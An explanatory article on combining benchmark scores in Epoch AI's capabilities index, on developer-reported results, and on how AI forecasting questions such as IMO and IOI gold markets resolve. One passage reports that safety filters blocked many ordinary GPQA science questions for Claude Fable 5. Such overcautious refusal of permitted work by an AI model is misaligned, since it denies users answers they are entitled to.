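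Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. If a developer reported 72% on one of them when the true score was 67%, the five extra points, taken alone, would raise the model's implied capability by 1.1 on ARC-AGI and by 3.0 on WeirdML. The same reporting error distorts the estimate more on a benchmark with a shallower slope, though the model's other scores reduce the effect in the full index.

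The current version produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of one best fit. It lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks, and starts by assuming that scores typically scatter by about 10 points around an expected score of 50%. The scatter shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o1-mini has an index value of 136.6 with a 90% interval of 133.0 to 138.0, while the later o1 has 142.7 with a narrower interval of 140.9 to 143.7.

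### How the index treats different sources

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from external leaderboards and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14. Most of these 14 are older tests, such as MMLU, which help place earlier and weaker models on the scale. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering scores. It relies on the other 45 benchmarks to limit the effect, since their scores appear whether or not they flatter the developer.

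The statistical model has no term for the source of a score, so it uses a developer's figure without correction. The effect depends on how many developers inflate their scores. If every developer overstated its MMLU score by a similar amount, the fit would treat MMLU as an easier benchmark, and the AI systems' relative positions would barely change. If only one did, the estimate for its system would rise relative to the others. The noise term would make the fit rely less on a benchmark with many inconsistent scores, but it wouldn't identify which scores were wrong.

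When a model has several scores on a benchmark from different effort settings or hosts, Epoch AI keeps the highest, because the index is meant to show the most a model can do. This avoids penalising a model for a faulty host, but it slightly favours models that people have tested in many settings, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Double counting can happen between benchmarks as well as between reports. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Epoch AI avoids one such case by using only the corrected version of FrontierMath when a model has been tested on both versions.

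The intervals also can't reveal an error shared by all of a model's scores. If a developer has trained its model specifically to do well on benchmarks, the scores may agree closely and still overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Epoch AI says the index overestimates some models for this reason.

### When not to average

Averaging makes sense when two reports are meant to measure the same thing and differ through bias or chance. A simple check is to divide the difference between them by its uncertainty. In the worked example, the corrected report of 59 ± 5.8 and the independent run of 54 ± 3 differ by 5 points, which is an ordinary disagreement given the uncertainty of √(5.8² + 3²), or 6.6. If the developer had reported 85, the difference would be 28 points, more than four times its uncertainty, and the forecaster should look for the cause before combining the reports.

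Reported scores for the same model often differ because they were measured under different conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, and the average, 81.3%, doesn't describe its performance with either. A forecaster should use the score whose conditions match the forecasting question, and can assign a probability to each harness if the question doesn't specify one.

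Anthropic's safety filters blocked many science questions before they reached Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when they counted as failures. The higher score describes what a customer gets with the older model as a backup, and the lower one what a customer gets without it. Neither score, nor their average of 74.4%, measures how well Fable 5 itself would have answered all the questions.

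Scores on different benchmarks can also conflict because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and that several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. For a question about one kind of task, a forecaster should therefore rely more on benchmarks of that kind than on the overall index.

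Another option is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four and places groups of people on the same scales, from the average person to committees of experts. The extra detail makes the results less stable. In four of its ten runs, the software converged on a second solution that placed the human groups slightly differently and shifted its estimated dates by a few months to years.

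## Using the estimate in trends and forecasting questions

Extending a trend can nearly double an error in its newest score. A forecasting question can also resolve "No" even though AI systems have the ability it covers.

### A wrong last point

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in three consecutive quarters were 30, 36 and 42, all from independent runs. In the fourth quarter, a developer reports 53 for a model that would score 48 in an independent run. A forecaster fits a straight line to the four scores and extends it by four more quarters.

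With the quarters numbered 1 to 4, their average is 2.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The last quarter is 1.5 above the average. An error of 5 points there raises the slope by 1.5 × 5 / 5, or 1.5 points per quarter, and the average score by 5/4, or 1.25 points. Quarter 8 is 5.5 quarters above the average, so the forecast for it rises by

1.25 + 5.5 × 1.5 = 9.5 points

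The line reaches 81.5 instead of 72. The error has less effect when the record is longer. With eight quarterly scores, the same error in the last score would raise a forecast four quarters later by only 3.75 points.

Forecasters can give less weight to uncertain scores. If each independent score has an uncertainty of 3 points and the developer's has 6, the weighting used for combining reports gives the developer's score a quarter of the weight of each independent score. Forecasters can also rerun the forecast without the doubtful score.

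| Treatment of the reported 53 | Forecast for quarter 8 | Uncertainty from errors in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight as the others | 81.5 | ± 12.4 |
| A quarter of the weight | 77.0 | ± 10.4 |
| Left out | 72.0 | ± 12.8 |

Leaving the score out gives exactly the right answer here only because the first three scores lie on a straight line. With real data, a forecast from three scores is very sensitive to errors in any of them, so its uncertainty is the largest in the table. The rerun is most useful for checking whether the forecaster would make the same decision at 72 as at 81.5. If so, the doubtful score doesn't matter. The true range is wider in every row because progress may speed up or slow down. A straight line is also the wrong shape for scores close to 100%.

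Using one reporter and one protocol throughout also helps. If the developer had supplied all four scores and each was 5 points too high, the slope would be right and the forecast would also be 5 points too high. If the first three were 5 points too high and an independent tester measured the fourth correctly, progress would seem to slow down and the forecast would be 4.5 points too low.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, may also have started from too high a score. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the best actual score at 74.5% and called progress surprisingly slow. But the 72% was presumably OpenAI's announced score for o3, 71.7%, which the organisers of a forecasting survey later refused to count because it was the best of five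 attempts. The best score they accepted for December 2024 was 62%. Measured from 62%, the best score rose 12.5 points, almost the 13 points the scenario had predicted.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

That survey shows how forecasters treated o3's scores before anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed them. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict results for the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. Of the 413 respondents on the final leaderboard, 138 forecast before the announcement and 275 after it (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*).

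The organisers gave respondents the best existing score on each benchmark as a starting point, and o3 substantially changed two of these scores. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research tasks. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, a RE-Bench score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and a score of 1 matches that of an expert's solution.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Starting score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
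|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | unchanged | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | unchanged | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath happened to fall close to the outcome, but it pooled two groups whose medians both missed. Epoch AI puts the median before o3 at about 30% below the outcome and the median after o3 at about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues report that the earlier median was below 24%. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

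A forecaster who refused to count o3's score would have had much the same evidence as the earlier group, who forecast without it, and would probably have missed by about 30 points. Respondents who had seen the score missed by about 10 points. They did better even though Epoch AI later measured the released o3 at about 10%, because models were improving quickly, as the announcement had indicated.

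The survey's starting score of 24% was itself an estimate. OpenAI had announced over 25%, but the organisers were unsure how the cost of the run compared with the cost of human work, so they adjusted the score and marked it as unconfirmed. The starting score was based on OpenAI's result, while Epoch AI produced the year-end score of 40.7%. The rise was about 17 points from the survey's starting score, but 22 points from 18.7%, Epoch AI's own highest score for o3.

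On SWE-bench Verified, trusting the report probably made forecasts worse. The median forecast was 7 points too high, even though some respondents were still reasoning from 55%, which would have pulled it down. They probably used that figure because the organisers updated the starting scores only several weeks after the survey opened. Forecasts were also high because some forecasters expected developers to concentrate on this benchmark, and others expected a quick rise to about 90%, where they thought scores would level off. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

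Cybench shows how missing a report altogether can make forecasts less accurate. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was a gain of 27 points. If respondents had added the same gain to 45%, they would have predicted 72% and halved their error. Some also expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would invite scrutiny. It was reasonable to consider what companies would publish as well as what models could do, but these respondents overestimated the companies' reluctance.

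Two of the outcomes are less certain than they appear. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. A July update also changed most of the benchmark's tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so the starting score and the outcome come from partly different tests.

The RE-Bench question covered all seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 comes from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. The model would need to average (7 × 1.1 − 5 × 1.13) / 2, or about 1.03, on the other two for its seven-task average to reach the median forecast of 1.1. If it scored 0.5 on both, its seven-task average would be 0.95. Newer models that nobody had tested on RE-Bench might have done better, so the forecast could have been too high or too low.

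Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. The OSWorld share may date from before the update. These results suggest that forecasters were about right on how uncertain benchmark scores were, even while the evidence was changing. But five benchmarks in one year are a small test, and the same few models produced most of the results, so one unexpected model could have pushed several outcomes outside the ranges at once.

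### Ability and resolution

Suppose a question asks whether an AI will win IMO gold, and there is a 0.7 chance that a capable system will exist by the deadline. If it exists, there is a 0.8 chance that someone will publish the result in time. If they do, there is a 0.5 chance that the named source will accept it. The chance of a "Yes" is

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28

Although the forecaster thinks the ability will probably exist, they should still bet on "No" at even odds. If the question accepted any credible announcement, the last factor might be 0.95, and the chance of a "Yes" would be 0.53.

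This estimate leaves out mistaken acceptances. If the source has a 5% chance of accepting a false claim when no capable system exists, that adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, bringing the total to just under 0.3. The correction is small for most questions, but it matters when a capable system is very unlikely to exist.

With these publication and acceptance rates, a market price of 28 cents for a contract that pays a dollar on "Yes" is consistent with a 70% chance that the ability will exist, not just a 28% chance. A "No" outcome is also weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 0.72 chance of a "No", 0.42 comes from cases in which the system exists but the question still resolves "No". After a "No", the forecaster should still think there is a 58% chance (0.42 / 0.72) that the system exists.

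### Gold at the 2025 IMO

Forecasting sites differed on whether an AI had won IMO gold in 2025, even after OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's announcements that July.

On Polymarket, where people trade with real money, 929 traders put about $1 million into the question. In late trades listed by Struct, which displays Polymarket data, "No" cost 99.9 cents on the dollar. A "Yes" required one of two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The opening question in the rules, whether "any AI gets a gold medal", suggests a "Yes" when read alone. The IMO Grand Challenge required developers to release the system as open source before the contest began, and neither Google nor OpenAI had done so. In terms of the calculation above, the ability existed and companies had published the results,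 but traders gave acceptance almost no chance.

Someone scoring old forecasts should take the outcome from the market's own page, because a price of 99.9 cents is not a formal outcome. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had nearly the same sources: the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO prize.

Polymarket used the same two sources again for 2026. In June, before that year's IMO, "Yes" cost about 82 cents, according to Struct. Traders may have expected an open system to win one of the prizes, or they may not have read past the first sentence of the rules. With only 99 traders and about $6,000 traded, the price is weak evidence for either explanation.

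On Manifold, where people trade mostly with play money, the largest market on the subject was *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It was to resolve "Yes" if either Paul Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The two AI safety researchers had disagreed publicly about whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025, with Christiano putting the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. The market stood at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest and rose to about 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

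Christiano explained beforehand what he would accept:

- Developers had to build the system before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems and had to submit a single proof for each one.
- Only complete solutions counted.
- A company could mark its own proofs, provided its verdict looked defensible.
- If it announced the result within a week, he would assume that it had not adjusted the system, unless there were clear signs that it had.

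OpenAI's result appears to meet these conditions. OpenAI used its own markers, reported two sessions of 4.5 hours and announced the result within days. A question that required official marking would have excluded OpenAI's result and accepted Google's.

Even with this much detail, traders disagreed about the rules. Some wanted to count a new model's performance on the 2024 problems, until Christiano said he would judge only on the 2025 contest, according to comments on Manifold. Another trader asked what would happen if a model won gold but its computing time was unclear and neither man made a statement. The market's creator thought this was unlikely and suggested waiting for more information. Manifold also opened a sweepstakes version, then cancelled it because the criteria were "not really good enough", according to a comment on the site.

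The result was open to interpretation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) points out that Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it.

Narrower questions had different answers. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "No" on 29 July because no public model came close to gold in MathArena's tests. One trader objected that Huang and Yang had reached the gold cutoff with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The market's creator rejected that result because the model had received hints. However, the creator offered to pay "Yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if a prompting method that won gold on the 2025 problems also won gold, or came close, on the 2026 problems with the same models. This was a good test because nobody could have fitted the method to problems that did not exist yet.

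Metaculus's question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) required an open-source system, so the July results did not settle it. In November 2025 the question was still unresolved, with a median forecast of August 2026. Because all these outcomes are compatible with the same facts, a forecaster who uses past resolutions as evidence of AI progress has to read the rules behind each one.

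### Gold in informatics

Another question resolved earlier than a strict reading of similar rules might have allowed. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question, was about the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Metaculus resolved it to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the median forecast of 28 November.

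The Metaculus outcome was probably based on an OpenAI paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A trader cited it in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, a market that copied the Metaculus outcome and resolved "Yes" in April. OpenAI had entered the 2024 contest with a specialised system, o1-ioi, which scored 213 of 600 points within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. Gold required about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems with the 50-submission limit, and it scored 395.64, above the gold cutoff.

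OpenAI therefore ran the test itself, after the contest, on problems that were already public. Under Manifold's rules, the system should not use data uploaded after the latest contest. The paper reports that this version of o3 had "additional fresher training data" compared with the version used in the paper's other programming tests. That doesn't show that o3 had seen the problems, but a strict judge would have asked for the date of the newest training data.

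In a second Manifold market, traders bet on whether an AI would win IOI gold before 2025. Manifold resolved it "No" on 1 January, about a month before Metaculus settled its question. OpenAI had announced o3 by then, so a system with the ability may have existed before the deadline, and the "No" shows only that nobody had published a qualifying result.

OpenAI later produced stronger evidence. At the 2025 IOI, its system competed in the online track under the same five-hour and 50-submission limits as the students, and it placed behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. If Metaculus had waited for that result, the question would have resolved about six months later, still before the median forecast, and the forecasters' error would have been less than four months instead of nearly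 ten.

### How to write a question

Forecasting questions about AI often have unclear rules. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, guesses that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold are ambiguous enough to shift his probability by more than 10%. He notes that most benchmark questions don't specify whether a system may use majority voting or web search. These are one experienced forecaster's guesses, but the IMO markets show how much such details can matter.

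The question should name who marks the answers and who announces the result, and the writer should check what those bodies require. Polymarket named sources whose conditions were much narrower than its question. A source can also change its scale. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings, but OpenAI replaced the rating system in April 2025. In May, the organisers expected to leave the questions on persuasion and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unresolved, but they eventually resolved the weapons question "Yes" and left only the persuasion question unresolved. If the survey had named a fallback source, forecasters would have known in advance what to expect.

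Test conditions need the same care and may reasonably differ between benchmarks. The AI Digest organisers accepted only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, because a programmer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests that would identify the best of five attempts. On RE-Bench, they accepted the best of 128 attempts if the whole run cost less than human work. Fixing the conditions in advance also prevents developers from choosing favourable ones. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported AI result from the 2025 IMO if the developer had not disclosed its method before the contest. He pointed out that a team could improve its apparent success rate by submitting only its best solutions, or by withdrawing silently when it had none.

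Question writers should state whether a deadline applies to building the system, running the test or publishing the result. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* allowed one month after the contest for reliable publications to report a result. According to Struct's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition*, Polymarket allowed an extra month for late information in one of its markets on AI events and specified how the market would resolve if nothing clear had emerged by then.

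Finally, the rules should state how long corrections count. Human testers had completed 72.4% of the original OSWorld tasks. The first reported AI score, 66.3%, was below that level, and the updated score, 72.6%, was just above it, so the update would have changed the answer to a question about matching people from "No" to "Yes". The rules should also cover rounding and exact ties. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a score exactly on the boundary between two ranges counted toward the higher one.

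A question about the 2027 IMO could fix all of this in one paragraph:

> Will an AI system reach the gold cutoff at the 2027 IMO? This resolves "Yes" if, by 31 August 2027, the IMO or a named IMO official confirms that coordinators gave an AI system's proofs at least as many points as students needed for gold. The developer must state that it stopped changing the system before the exam, that the system had no internet access and at most 4.5 hours for each day's problems, and that it submitted one solution per problem. Only corrections that the IMO publishes by 30 September 2027 count. The question is void if coordinators mark no AI entries.

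This rule still relies on the developer's word for the test conditions, because in the past the IMO has confirmed only the marks. A stricter rule could require an outside observer, but then the question might measure only whether a company had invited one.

A question writer who wants to know about both ability and verification can ask whether a developer will announce a result and, separately, whether officials will confirm an announced result. If forecasters give the first a 60% chance and the second 45%, they expect officials to confirm three out of four such announcements.
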